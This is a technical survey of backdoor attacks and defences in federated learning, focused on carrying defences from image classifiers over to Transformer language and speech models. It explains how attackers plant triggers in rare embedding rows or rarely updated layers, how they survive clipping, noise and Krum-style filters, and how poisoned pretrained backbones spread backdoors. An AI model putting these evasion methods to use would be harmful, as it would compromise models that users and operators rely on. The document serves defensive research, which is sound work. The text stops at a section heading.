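# Extending Federated Backdoor Defences from Image Classifiers to Transformer Language and Speech Models

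## Federated learning, backdoors and the defences built on image classifiers

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. A central server holds the shared model. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. They train copies of the model on their own data and send back only the resulting parameters. The method suits data that people would rather not hand over, such as what they type on a phone keyboard or say to a voice assistant.

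Because federated learning keeps clients' data private, the server cannot check what a client trained on. A client can use this to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Researchers have proposed many defences since about 2017, but they designed and tested most of them on convolutional networks that sort small images into about ten classes. Most language and speech systems today use the Transformer, a network built from different parts. Whether a defence still works on a Transformer depends on how the defence works in detail, so this section describes those details first.

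### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated averaging, the standard procedure, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) still lists it as the most widely used way of combining client models.

A round starts when the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model, a long list of numbers $w_t$. Each selected client $k$ cuts its $n_k$ training examples into small batches and runs ordinary gradient descent over them for a few passes. This gives it a model of its own, $w_{t+1}^k$, which it sends back. The server then takes a weighted average:

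$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of selected clients and $n$ is the number of examples they hold between them. The weights add up to one, so an equivalent way to write the same step is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k,\qquad \Delta_k=w_{t+1}^k-w_t .$$

The difference $\Delta_k$ is the client update, and most of the defences below act on it. Each client reports the $n_k$ that determines its weight, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a client can lie about the size of its dataset to gain influence. Many defences therefore weight all clients equally.

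Honest clients send very different updates because their data differ. McMahan and colleagues measured how such differences affect training on handwritten digits. When they shuffled the images among 100 clients, a small convolutional network reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds. With the same settings, it took 229 rounds when most clients had only two of the ten digits. Averaging still worked, but the updates would have varied widely even with no attacker present, and every defence has to distinguish a backdoor from that ordinary variation.

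### What a backdoor is and how to measure it

The usual form of the problem comes from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018). In its image example, the shared model classifies ordinary cars correctly but labels any car with a racing stripe as a bird. In its text example, a next-word predictor suggests a word of the attacker's choosing after a particular opening phrase. These backdoors work without anyone tampering with the input when the model is in use, so an innocent user who types the phrase can set one off. Other backdoors do require tampering, such as those triggered by a small pattern of pixels that the attacker stamps on a picture. An attacker may need very few clients. In the word-prediction task, eight of about 80,000 participants were enough to make the backdoor work half the time.

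Researchers evaluate backdoor attacks and defences by attack success rate and main-task performance. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that give the attacker's chosen output. For a classifier, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, define it as the proportion of triggered test samples that the model assigns to the target label. For a model that generates text, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust Are Language Models against Backdoors in Federated Learning?*, count the triggered inputs for which the model produces the intended next word or word piece. Main-task performance is how well the model does on inputs without a trigger, which both a good attack and a good defence should preserve.

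Backdoor success rate and main-task accuracy are both hard to interpret without a baseline. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report one failed attack with a success rate of 10%, which is the rate expected by chance when a tenth of the test images are birds. In next-word prediction, a healthy model normally has a main-task accuracy of about 22%, so a drop of two percentage points means losing about 9% of its correct predictions.

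Who holds the poisoned data also matters. A malicious client plants the backdoor on purpose and controls its own training as well as its data, so it can enlarge its update or shape it to look ordinary. An affected client is honest but has unknowingly picked up poisoned examples, for instance from a public dataset, which is the first of the three threat scenarios Li and colleagues describe. It trains as instructed and sends the resulting update unaltered, so a defence that checks for signs of manipulation may find none.

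### Limiting and blurring every update

Kim and colleagues divide the defences into two families. Perturbation defences treat all updates alike, limiting their size or adding noise. Screening defences compare the updates and drop or down-weight the suspicious ones.

The simplest perturbation defence is norm clipping. A malicious client that wants its change to survive averaging with dozens of others has a reason to send a very large update, so the server sets a maximum length $M$ and shrinks anything longer:

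$$\tilde\Delta_k=\Delta_k\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{M}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert_2}\right)$$

The length $\lVert\Delta_k\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares over all the parameters at once. Clipping leaves the direction of an update untouched. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested it on handwritten characters from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round and a backdoor that turned certain writers' 7s into 1s. They gave the attacker the advantage of knowing $M$. In most rounds nine in ten honest updates had a length below 2. With one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the backdoor at almost no cost to the main task, and a limit of 5 did not. The useful range was narrow, in other words, and it sat just above the honest updates of one particular five-layer convolutional network. (Anyone reproducing the method should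 note that Sun and colleagues print the clipped updates as a plain sum. Kim and colleagues average them, which is the form that fits federated averaging.)

Weak differential privacy adds a second step. After clipping and averaging, the server adds a small random number to every parameter:

$$\tilde w_{t+1}=w_{t+1}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn independently for each parameter. Full differential privacy mathematically guarantees that the output reveals almost nothing about any single contributor, and it usually requires a lot of noise. Sun and colleagues gave up that guarantee and added only as much noise as seemed to disturb the backdoor. A limit of 5 had failed on its own, but combining it with noise weakened the backdoor without much harm to the main task. They give no rule for choosing the amount of noise. Their text gives 0.025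 as the variance, while their figure gives it as $\sigma$, a roughly sixfold difference in standard deviation.

Neither defence requires the server to compare clients with each other, so in principle both can work alongside secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates.

### Comparing updates: Multi-Krum and the median

The best-known screening rules come from research on Byzantine failures, the computer scientist's name for machines that may send anything at all. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, first proved that no fixed weighted average is safe, since a single such machine can pull the result to any value. Their alternative, Krum, scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours:

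$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert_2^2$$

If the server receives $n$ updates and must tolerate up to $f$ malicious ones, $\mathcal N_i$ holds the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ lowest-scoring updates, so it discards fewer honest updates. The score counts only near neighbours because, if it covered all updates, a few colluding clients could submit distant vectors that shift the centre of the whole group and get an accomplice's update selected.

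The proof for Krum rests on three conditions. The first is $2f+2<n$. The second is that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, which real clients with their different habits do not satisfy. The third is that honest clients agree well enough:

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt d\,\sigma<\lVert g\rVert$$

In this formula, $d$ is the number of parameters, $\sigma$ the spread of honest updates in each parameter, $g$ the true gradient, and $\eta(n,f)$ a factor that depends on the numbers of clients and attackers. When the honest updates vary too much relative to the true gradient, the proof does not guarantee protection.

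Even the first condition is easier to break than it looks, because it applies to each round and not to the whole population. Sun and colleagues note that under random selection the number of malicious clients in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and each round draws ten, Krum's condition allows at most three malicious clients in a round, but by calculation about 11% of rounds contain four or more. If only ten of the 100 are malicious, the figure falls below 1%.

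Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, yet nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, did so. They measure a rule $F$ by a robustness coefficient,

$$\kappa^\star(F)=\sup\frac{\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert^2}{\frac1{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2},$$

where $S$ is the set of $n-f$ honest updates, $\bar x_S$ their average, and the supremum runs over every possible set of updates and every choice of $S$. The coefficient is the worst squared error the attackers can cause, in units of the honest clients' own variance. (Their score counts one more neighbour than the 2017 version.) For ten updates with two malicious ones, and $m=8$, their formulas put the coefficient somewhere between 1.3 and 4.4. For Krum the upper bound is 7.8.

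This guarantee limits how far the aggregate can be from the honest average, and the permitted distance grows as the honest clients' updates differ more. It doesn't rule out a backdoor, which can be a small shift in the right few parameters, well inside that distance. Bagdasaryan and colleagues make the same objection, writing that such rules are meant to ensure convergence "but not integrity".

The coordinate-wise median avoids choosing between clients altogether. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define it one parameter at a time:

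$$g_k=\operatorname{med}\{x_k^1,\dots,x_k^m\}$$

For each parameter $k$, the server takes the median of the $m$ clients' values. A few extreme values cannot move the median far. Yin and colleagues prove good error rates for this method, again assuming that every client's data come from the same distribution.

In text models, taking the median of client updates can stop training from changing the vectors of rare words, whether they are backdoor triggers or ordinary vocabulary. Researchers working on image classifiers had no reason to notice this side effect. In the word predictor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the table of word vectors makes up 94% of the weights, and a client changes only the vectors of words that occur in its own data. If fewer than half of the clients in a round use a given word, the median change to that word's vector is exactly zero.

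### FLAME: clustering, clipping and noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) combined the two families in *FLAME*. They reasoned that enough noise can remove any backdoor, and that removing the worst updates first reduces the noise needed. Each round has three stages.

First the server computes the cosine distance between every pair of local models,

$$c_{ij}=1-\frac{W_i\cdot W_j}{\lVert W_i\rVert\,\lVert W_j\rVert},$$

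which depends on direction only, so enlarging a vector does not change it. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups without a preset number of clusters, looks for a group of at least $n/2+1$ models. The server discards everything outside that group. The size requirement is what lets FLAME handle several backdoors at once, since each becomes an outlier, and it is also why the method needs malicious clients to be a minority.

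The server then clips the surviving updates to an adaptive limit. It measures the length $e_i$ of every update and sets the limit to the median, $S_t=\operatorname{median}(e_1,\dots,e_n)$. It scales any surviving update longer than $S_t$ down to that length, then averages the surviving updates with equal weights. An adaptive limit makes sense because honest updates get shorter as training goes on.

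Last, the server adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the limit:

$$\sigma=\lambda S_t,\qquad \lambda=\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

The symbols $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the usual parameters of differential privacy, and smaller values mean stronger privacy.

Two details vary between versions and can change the outcome. The formula above computes the cosine distance between whole local models, whereas Kim and colleagues compute it between updates. Because all local models start from the same global model, whole models point in nearly the same direction, especially when clients only fine-tune a large pretrained network. The median length also differs. Nguyen and colleagues take it over all clients, including discarded ones, so that it stays within the honest range even if the clustering discards honest clients by mistake. The formula printed by Kim and colleagues takes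 it over only the clients that were kept.

In one experiment on network traffic from household devices, with 40 malicious clients out of 100, the stages worked better together than noise did alone. With only noise at $\sigma=0.01$, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Removing the backdoor with noise alone required ten times as much noise, and main-task accuracy fell to 54.2%. With clustering and clipping in place, $\sigma=0.01$ was enough to remove the backdoor, and main-task accuracy stayed at 100%. In another test, the attackers varied their share of poisoned data so that no gap separated them from the honest clients. Clustering alone then failed completely to stop the backdoor, but the full sequence still stopped it.

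Nguyen and colleagues also compared FLAME with earlier defences against one strong attack. Each cell below shows the attack success rate followed by the main-task accuracy, both as percentages.

| Task | No defence | Krum | Clipping and noise | Median | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word (Reddit) | 100 / 22.6 | 100 / 9.6 | 14 / 18.9 | 0 / 22 | 0 / 22.3 |
| Images (CIFAR-10) | 81.9 / 89.8 | 100 / 56.7 | 0 / 78.9 | 0 / 50.1 | 0 / 91.9 |
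| Device traffic | 100 / 100 | 100 / 84 | 14.8 / 82.3 | 0 / 87.7 | 0 / 99.8 |

Krum did worse than no defence because it discarded so many honest updates. The median removed every backdoor but cut the image model's accuracy by almost half, while on Reddit it barely reduced accuracy. These results warrant caution because they cover only one attack and the FLAME team ran the comparison themselves.

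The theory behind the noise covers linear models, and for deep networks Nguyen and colleagues rely on experiments. In their next-word experiments, Kim and colleagues set $\lambda=0.001$. With $\delta=10^{-5}$, that corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of roughly 4,800, which is far too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so $\lambda$ has to be set by tuning. The same $\lambda$ also adds more noise, relative to the clipping limit, in larger models. The total length of the noise is about $\lambda S_t\sqrt d$, which is 1.6 times the clipping limit for the CIFAR-10 network, with 2.7 million parameters, and ten times the limit for a model with 100 million.

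### Inspecting or pruning the trained model

Other defences leave clients' updates unchanged and repair the model after training. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg started from the observation that triggered images activate neurons that stay idle on clean ones. They ranked the neurons of the last convolutional layer by average activity on clean inputs and removed the least active. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) adapts this method to a server with no data. Each client ranks the neurons of that layer on its own images, and the server averages the ranks and prunes in that order. Both methods need convolution channels, which are separate feature detectors that a defender can switch off individually. A Transformer's main layers have no such channels, so the defender would have to choose another unit to prune and show that backdoors are concentrated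 in it.

For each output class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pixel change that pushes any image into that class. A class that needs a suspiciously small change is probably the target of a backdoor. The search uses gradients to adjust pixels by tiny amounts, but words are discrete and cannot be adjusted this way. The search must also run once per class, which is quick for ten classes but slow for a 50,000-word vocabulary, and it has no obvious meaning when the output is a whole sentence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues judged that the method works only for pixel patterns in image classifiers with few classes, and that two similar methods, STRIP and DeepInspect, are also limited to pixel patterns.

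### Convolutional networks, LSTMs and Transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Each filter, or channel, uses the same few weights at every position to detect one local pattern, such as an edge, and later layers combine these patterns into larger ones. Every client's images pass through all the filters, so every client's training updates nearly all the weights.

An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Small trained gates control what it keeps, forgets and passes on. The network uses the same weights at every step. Information about the start of a sentence can reach the end only through the memory.

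A Transformer handles all positions in parallel, and it has four kinds of parts that matter here.

- The embedding table holds one row of numbers for each token, meaning a word or piece of a word. The model looks up the row and adds a second vector for the token's position. Ordinary training data change only the input rows of the tokens they contain.
- Attention lets each position draw on others. The layer computes how relevant each other token is to the current one and takes a weighted mix of their contents. Several such "heads" run side by side with separate weights.
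- Feed-forward layers process each position on its own, through a wide hidden layer. In the usual design they hold about twice as many weights as attention.
- Layer normalisation rescales the numbers at each position to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies and shifts them by trained values. These values are few, but they act on everything that passes through.

Kim and colleagues summarise one layer as $h_i^{(l)}=h_i^{(l-1)}+a_i^{(l)}+m_i^{(l)}$, where attention adds $a_i^{(l)}$ and the feed-forward part adds $m_i^{(l)}$ to the previous vector for token $i$. Each token can attend to the whole input in encoder models such as BERT, which suits classification, but only to itself and earlier tokens in decoder models such as GPT-2, which suits generating text. Speech transformers take short slices of sound instead of words, often after a few convolutional layers, so they have no table of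 input words.

Flattening an update puts all these parts into one long vector. Norm clipping, Krum and FLAME as described above compute a single length or distance over that vector, regardless of which part each number belongs to.

Large Transformers bring one more change. Training all their weights on a phone is expensive, so clients often train a LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation). The original weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen, and the model uses

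$$W=W_0+BA$$

in its place. If $W_0$ has $p$ rows and $q$ columns, $B$ is $p\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times q$, with $r$ a small number such as 8. (Most versions also multiply $BA$ by a fixed constant.) For a square matrix with 768 rows, the pair holds 12,288 trainable numbers where the full matrix has 589,824. The client sends only $A$ and $B$, so a defence that compares updates is now comparing the factors of a change, and not the change itself.

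### Old results with the label "text" or "speech"

Much of the early literature reports success on language or speech, but almost all of those results come from other networks and so provide little direct evidence about Transformers. McMahan and colleagues trained LSTMs on Shakespeare and on social-media posts, the larger with about 5 million parameters. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a two-layer LSTM with 10 million parameters. The Reddit figures in the FLAME comparison come from an LSTM with about 20 million. The speech-recognition test in *Fine-Pruning* used AlexNet, a convolutional network designed for images.

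Some of this evidence may still carry over to Transformers. An LSTM for text has an embedding table much like a Transformer's, and rarely used rows could well behave similarly in both. But an LSTM has no attention heads, and these models were small and trained in full, without a large pretrained network or adapters. A defence that works on one of them is therefore worth trying on a Transformer, but cannot be assumed to work there. Kim and colleagues later tested norm clipping, weak differential privacy, Multi-Krum and FLAME directly on BERT and GPT-2, and found that the screening defences generally worked better than the perturbation ones.

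## Which parts of a Transformer can carry a backdoor

A client can plant a backdoor only in weights that it trains. In full fine-tuning, that is the whole model, but many clients lack the hardware for this. *Federated Large Language Models* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes systems whose clients train only the bias terms, small modules inserted into a frozen model, or LoRA adapters (which bring their own risks). Freezing a part prevents clients from planting a backdoor in it, but whoever originally trained that part could already have planted one.

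### The embedding table

In text models the clearest case is the embedding table, where the row of a rare token gets almost no gradient from honest clients. Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, showed the consequence in a federated DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Suppose one of the $m$ clients in a round is malicious and changes the row of a rare trigger token. The average change to that row is then

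$$\bar\Delta_{\text{row}}=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Delta_{k,\text{row}}\approx\frac1m\,\Delta_{\text{malicious},\text{row}}$$

Averaging makes the change smaller, but hardly any honest update pulls against it, either in that round or in later ones.

Yoo and Kwak simulated 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. In one task, the model sorted newsgroup messages into twenty topics. With 1% of the clients malicious, the attack success rate at the end of training was between 87% and 98%, and it was highest when the clients' topics differed most. In the other task, judging film reviews as positive or negative, a malicious share of 0.1% was enough for a success rate above 90%. Main-task accuracy was practically the same as without an attack, so testing each submitted model on clean data would not expose the malicious client.

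Clipping did little because the change is small. One row of DistilBERT's embedding matrix holds 768 of the model's roughly 66 million parameters. With a clipping limit of 0.5, which didn't harm the main task, the backdoor was almost as strong at the end of training as it was without any defence. Adding noise also did little. The highest standard deviation that didn't noticeably harm the main task was 0.0005 per parameter, which gives the noise across one row a norm of only about 0.014. When Yoo and Kwak doubled the noise, performance on the main task dropped noticeably, and the attack success rate was still about 75%.

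The coordinate-wise median, which leaves rare rows almost untouched, stopped the backdoor even when the server applied it only to the embedding table and averaged everything else. The backdoor became noticeably stronger again when 20% of clients were malicious. Aggregation took four to five times as long as plain averaging. Multi-Krum also stopped the backdoor as long as fewer than 10% of clients were malicious, but it lowered main-task accuracy by about seven percentage points.

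A defender should therefore measure changes to the embedding table row by row. A row that moves a long way because of a single client deserves a closer look, although an honest client with an unusual vocabulary, such as a hospital, will produce the same pattern. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot determine how many clients changed a row, but it can still measure the row's total change. When Yoo and Kwak let the malicious client change the whole table instead of only the trigger's rows, both the main task and the backdoor performed worse, which suggests that a defender need only worry about a few rows.

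### Attention and feed-forward layers

Not every trigger has a row of its own, and the layers above the table offer similar hiding places. A common interpretation treats a feed-forward layer as a memory. Leaving out bias terms, its output at a position with vector $x$ is

$$m(x)=\sum_i f(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

where each key $k_i$ responds to some pattern in the text and each value $v_i$ is what the layer adds when that pattern occurs ($f$ is the activation function, which is close to zero for clearly negative inputs). The gradient for $v_i$ is proportional to $f(k_i\cdot x)$. If a key hardly responds to ordinary text, honest clients hardly change the value attached to it, just as they hardly change a rare token's row. These hidden units are also the natural candidates for anyone who wants to adapt *Fine-Pruning* to a Transformer.

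Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in *Neurotoxin* that backdoors last longer when confined to weights that honest clients rarely update. This held even for single-word triggers, whose backdoors honest training would normally overwrite. Choe, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *SDBA* that confining a backdoor to a few layers, mainly feed-forward ones in GPT-2, makes it more durable and harder to filter out. The length of an update over the whole model is a poor measure of a change in one layer, so a defender needs to compare that change with the normal spread of honest updates in the same layer.

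Attention is the only part of a Transformer that moves information between positions. A BERT classifier usually takes its answer from a summary token at the start of the text, so a trigger word further along can influence that answer only through attention. The effect of a backdoor may therefore be visible in the attention weights even when the client changed something else, such as the embedding table. To look for this effect, a defender has to run the model on inputs that contain the trigger, since inspecting the model's parameters is not enough.

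Layer normalisation is probably a less attractive target, because changing it affects every input and would tend to show up in main-task performance.

### The output layer

The last layer turns the final vector $h$ into a score $u_j\cdot h$ for each possible output $j$, and the scores into probabilities $p_j$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for row $u_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial u_j}=(p_j-y_j)\,h$$

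where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct output and 0 otherwise. Every row gets some gradient from every example, but for a word that is neither correct nor likely it is tiny.

GPT-2's output layer has 50,257 rows and shares its weights with the input embedding table. The shared table holds 38.6 million numbers, nearly a third of the smallest GPT-2. Rows for rare tokens change slightly more than in DistilBERT, so the median change to such a row will usually be small but not exactly zero. If the attacker's target word is common, its row changes in every honest update.

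A classifier has far fewer output rows than a language model. A backdoor that pushes inputs towards one class tends to change that class's row, but so does an honest client whose data come mostly from that class. A large change in one row is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless the defender knows roughly how labels vary across clients.

Checks on the rest of the model can miss a backdoor in the final classification layer. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on an image Transformer whose backdoor was only in that layer. Two of the detectors examine the vector that the earlier layers produce. One caught 50% of the triggered images, and the other caught 5% while flagging 11% of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing.

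### A backbone poisoned before federation starts

Most federated language projects start from a pretrained model that someone else made, and that model can already contain a backdoor, so the attacker need not be a client. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (Omar, 2023) describes attackers who publish such models in public repositories like Hugging Face and rely on the trigger still working after the victim retrains the model.

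*Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (2023) describes a less direct attack, in which the server uses a compromised foundation model to generate synthetic text, trains a starting model on that text and sends it to the clients. The honest clients then train the model on clean data, which should gradually weaken the backdoor. But a starting model that already suits the task needs only a few rounds of training, so the backdoor may still work when training ends.

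Screening defences can't catch a backdoor that is already in the starting model, because no client sends a malicious update. Clipping could make the backdoor last longer, since it limits the honest updates that would otherwise overwrite it. The server has to examine the starting model before the first round. It should also keep a copy, so that it can check whether a backdoor found later came from the clients.

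A general-purpose backbone is harder to examine than a finished classifier because it has no class labels yet. *Patronus* (2025) instead compares the vectors that the model produces for different sentences containing the same candidate trigger. The candidate is suspicious if unrelated sentences get nearly identical vectors. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) proposes two defences. One fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset. The other looks for trigger words by counting word frequencies in the training data, which a federated server does not have.

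### Types of trigger in text

*Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists characters, words, sentences, sentence structures and paraphrasing as triggers that researchers have used. The type of trigger affects where a defender should look.

| Trigger | Example | What a defender has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | "cf" | One row of the embedding table, and input text that reads oddly |
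| Whole sentence | "I watched this 3D movie" | A fixed phrase, but made of common words whose rows change all the time |
| Syntax | A particular sentence structure | No fixed words at all |
| Paraphrase style | Text rewritten by one particular model | No fixed words, and text that may read quite naturally |

Rare-token triggers are the easiest to catch in the input. A filter called Onion uses a language model to measure how surprising a text is, and a stray "cf" in a film review is very surprising. Shen and colleagues caution that such filters may work less well on triggers of several tokens. Syntax and paraphrase triggers don't correspond to any particular row of the embedding table, so the attention and feed-forward layers have to detect them. Inspecting the table will probably not find these triggers.

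*Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) reports that triggers made of inserted words have a notably higher attack success rate than stealthier triggers based on paraphrasing. A defence tested only on rare tokens has therefore been tested against a strong attack, but also the one that is easiest to detect.

Small variations in a trigger also matter. Raghuram and colleagues studied triggers that were moved elsewhere in the text, only partly included, or altered by replacing some words with synonyms. In Yoo and Kwak's federated experiments, the number and position of trigger words both affected the attack success rate. Two studies may therefore report different rates for the same attack because they inserted the trigger differently.

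### Reconstructing a trigger made of tokens

If a defender doesn't know the trigger, one approach is to work it out from the model, as Neural Cleanse does for images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes its search as one for a small mask $M$, which selects pixels, and a pattern $P$ to paste there, which together push every image into class $y$:

$$\min_{M,P}\ \mathbb E_x\,\mathcal L\big(f((1-M)\circ x+M\circ P),\,y\big)+\beta\lVert M\rVert_1$$

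Gradient descent cannot do the same for text, partly because words are discrete. Shen and colleagues also point out that the model converts a token into a vector by looking up a row in a table, and this lookup passes no gradient back to the choice of token.

A defender could optimise the embedding vector directly, but the result usually matches no token. BERT is trained only on the 30,522 vectors in its embedding table, and its behaviour between them is largely undefined, so many meaningless vectors will flip the output. Trying every token sequence is also impractical, since BERT's vocabulary allows about 28 trillion sequences of three tokens.

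The solution of Shen and colleagues is to search over mixtures of tokens. Each position in the candidate trigger is a weighted average of all $p$ rows $e(c_j)$ of the table:

$$v=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\alpha_j\,e(c_j),\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_{l=1}^{p}\exp(w_l/\lambda)}$$

Gradient descent can adjust the weights $w_j$, and the temperature $\lambda$ controls how much the result blends different tokens. The search runs smoothly at a high temperature but tends to end in a blend that doesn't match any real token. A low temperature puts almost all the weight on one token, but the search then easily gets stuck on a wrong one. The method therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it step by step. A genuine trigger should always give a very small loss, so if the loss stays large, the method raises the temperature again and resumes the search.

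Shen and colleagues tested this on 1,584 Transformers from TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoored models, and on 120 models with stealthier attacks. The method detected backdoors more accurately than four alternatives. Training the models to ignore the reconstructed triggers cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also describes PICCOLO, which replaces the table lookup with matrix multiplications that do pass gradients back. Its developers evaluated it on 3,839 text models. More recently, *BadLLM-TG* (2026) avoided gradients over tokens by using a large language model to propose triggers repeatedly, with the suspect model's loss as feedback. Further training on the triggers found this way reduced the average attack success rate by 76.2%.

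Trigger reconstruction is therefore possible for text, at least for classifiers. It needs only the global model and some clean text, so it is compatible with secure aggregation in federated learning. But the method of Shen and colleagues, like Neural Cleanse, runs one search per target class, so a large output vocabulary remains a problem. It also searches for a sequence of tokens, which can describe an inserted phrase exactly but a sentence structure only roughly.

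This difficulty comes from the data rather than the architecture, since it also arises with an LSTM that processes text but not with a Transformer that processes pixels.

### Vision Transformers: the same images in a different network

A Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. It uses the same trained matrix to turn every patch of every image into a vector, so it has no table of words with rarely used rows. Comparing Vision Transformers with convolutional networks on the same images therefore isolates the effect of the architecture. The studies below cover single models, not federated training, but they are relevant to which traces a backdoor leaves.

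*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) trained only the final layer of several pretrained networks on poisoned ImageNet data, then mapped the image regions that most influenced each prediction. The maps clearly highlighted the trigger, a small square patch, in Transformers but usually not in convolutional networks. This suggested the simple defence of covering the most influential spot with a black square before classifying the image. The table gives percentages before and after the defence.

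| Model | Type | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 61.4 → 16.4 | 79.0 → 76.9 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 83.9 → 31.0 | 85.3 → 74.2 |
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 34.8 → 37.2 | 73.9 → 63.5 |
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 55.0 → 49.0 | 71.6 → 59.0 |

Some of the contrast may come from the tools, since Subramanya and colleagues drew the maps for Transformers with an attention-based method and those for convolutional networks with other methods. They also made the black square the same size as the trigger, a size a real defender would not know.

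In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) removed or shuffled random patches of an image and counted how often the predicted label changed. In a Vision Transformer, removing patches quickly disabled a small local trigger but barely affected the recognition of clean images. Shuffling patches impaired the recognition of clean images, but a backdoor still worked if its trigger was blended into the whole image. An image is suspicious if its label changes unusually often under removal or unusually rarely under shuffling.

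Against a small local trigger on CIFAR-10, this test caught about 90% of triggered images in both a Vision Transformer and the convolutional ResNet18, but it wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean images in the Transformer and 10.7% in ResNet18. Against a blended trigger on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, it caught 91% of triggered images in the Transformer and only 12% in ResNet18. With the local trigger on TinyImageNet, however, it wrongly flagged 35% of clean images even in the Transformer.

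Later work has narrowed both findings. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that attention concentrated on one spot reveals a local trigger but not one spread over the whole image. Its test hides more and more of the image and tracks the vector the model produces. The vector changes gradually for a clean image, but for a triggered image it hardly changes at first and then jumps when the trigger stops working. The test works on convolutional networks as well as Transformers, so the sudden jump is not specific to attention.

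In *DetectViT*, published in November 2026, the same group retested patch processing against two newer attacks on Vision Transformers. It still caught 91% and 88% of triggered images, but with false alarms on 18% and 21% of clean ones. Their alternative compares the attention heads within a layer. Let $a_h$ be the share of attention that head $h$ gives to each patch when computing the image's summary token. The two scores are

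$$S_{\text{cons}}=\max_{\text{layers}}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{h<h'}\cos(a_h,a_{h'}),\qquad S_{\text{var}}=\max_{\text{layers}}\ \operatorname{Var}_h\big(H(a_h)\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is low when a head concentrates on a few patches. On clean images the heads look at different places and are about equally focused. A local trigger draws nearly all of them to the same spot, which raises the first score. A blended trigger captures some heads more than others, which raises the second. With thresholds set on 128 unrelated clean images, Huang and colleagues caught between 91% and 100% of triggered images in four attacks, with false alarms on 0.2% to 6% of clean ones.

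They also tested attackers who train the model to keep these scores normal, and they conclude that nobody can suppress the signals without destroying the backdoor. In one case, however, the attacker evaded detection completely and kept an attack success rate of 35%, down from 99%, with almost no loss on the main task.

A rare word used as a trigger in a sentence resembles a local trigger in an image, and a syntactic trigger resembles a blended one, so comparing attention heads in a similar way might work for text. In BERT, a defender could take the attention weights from the summary token. GPT-2 has no such token, so the defender would have to use another position, such as the last token, and measure again how much GPT-2's heads normally differ.

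## Why distance-based filters miss text backdoors

Krum, Multi-Krum and FLAME can detect a backdoor confined to one embedding row or a few hidden units only if it makes the whole update look unusual. In *Dim-Krum*, Zhang, Su and Sun (2022) worked out when this happens and used the result to design a filter for text models. Their measurements show that the theory explains only part of the problem.

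### Relative backdoor strength

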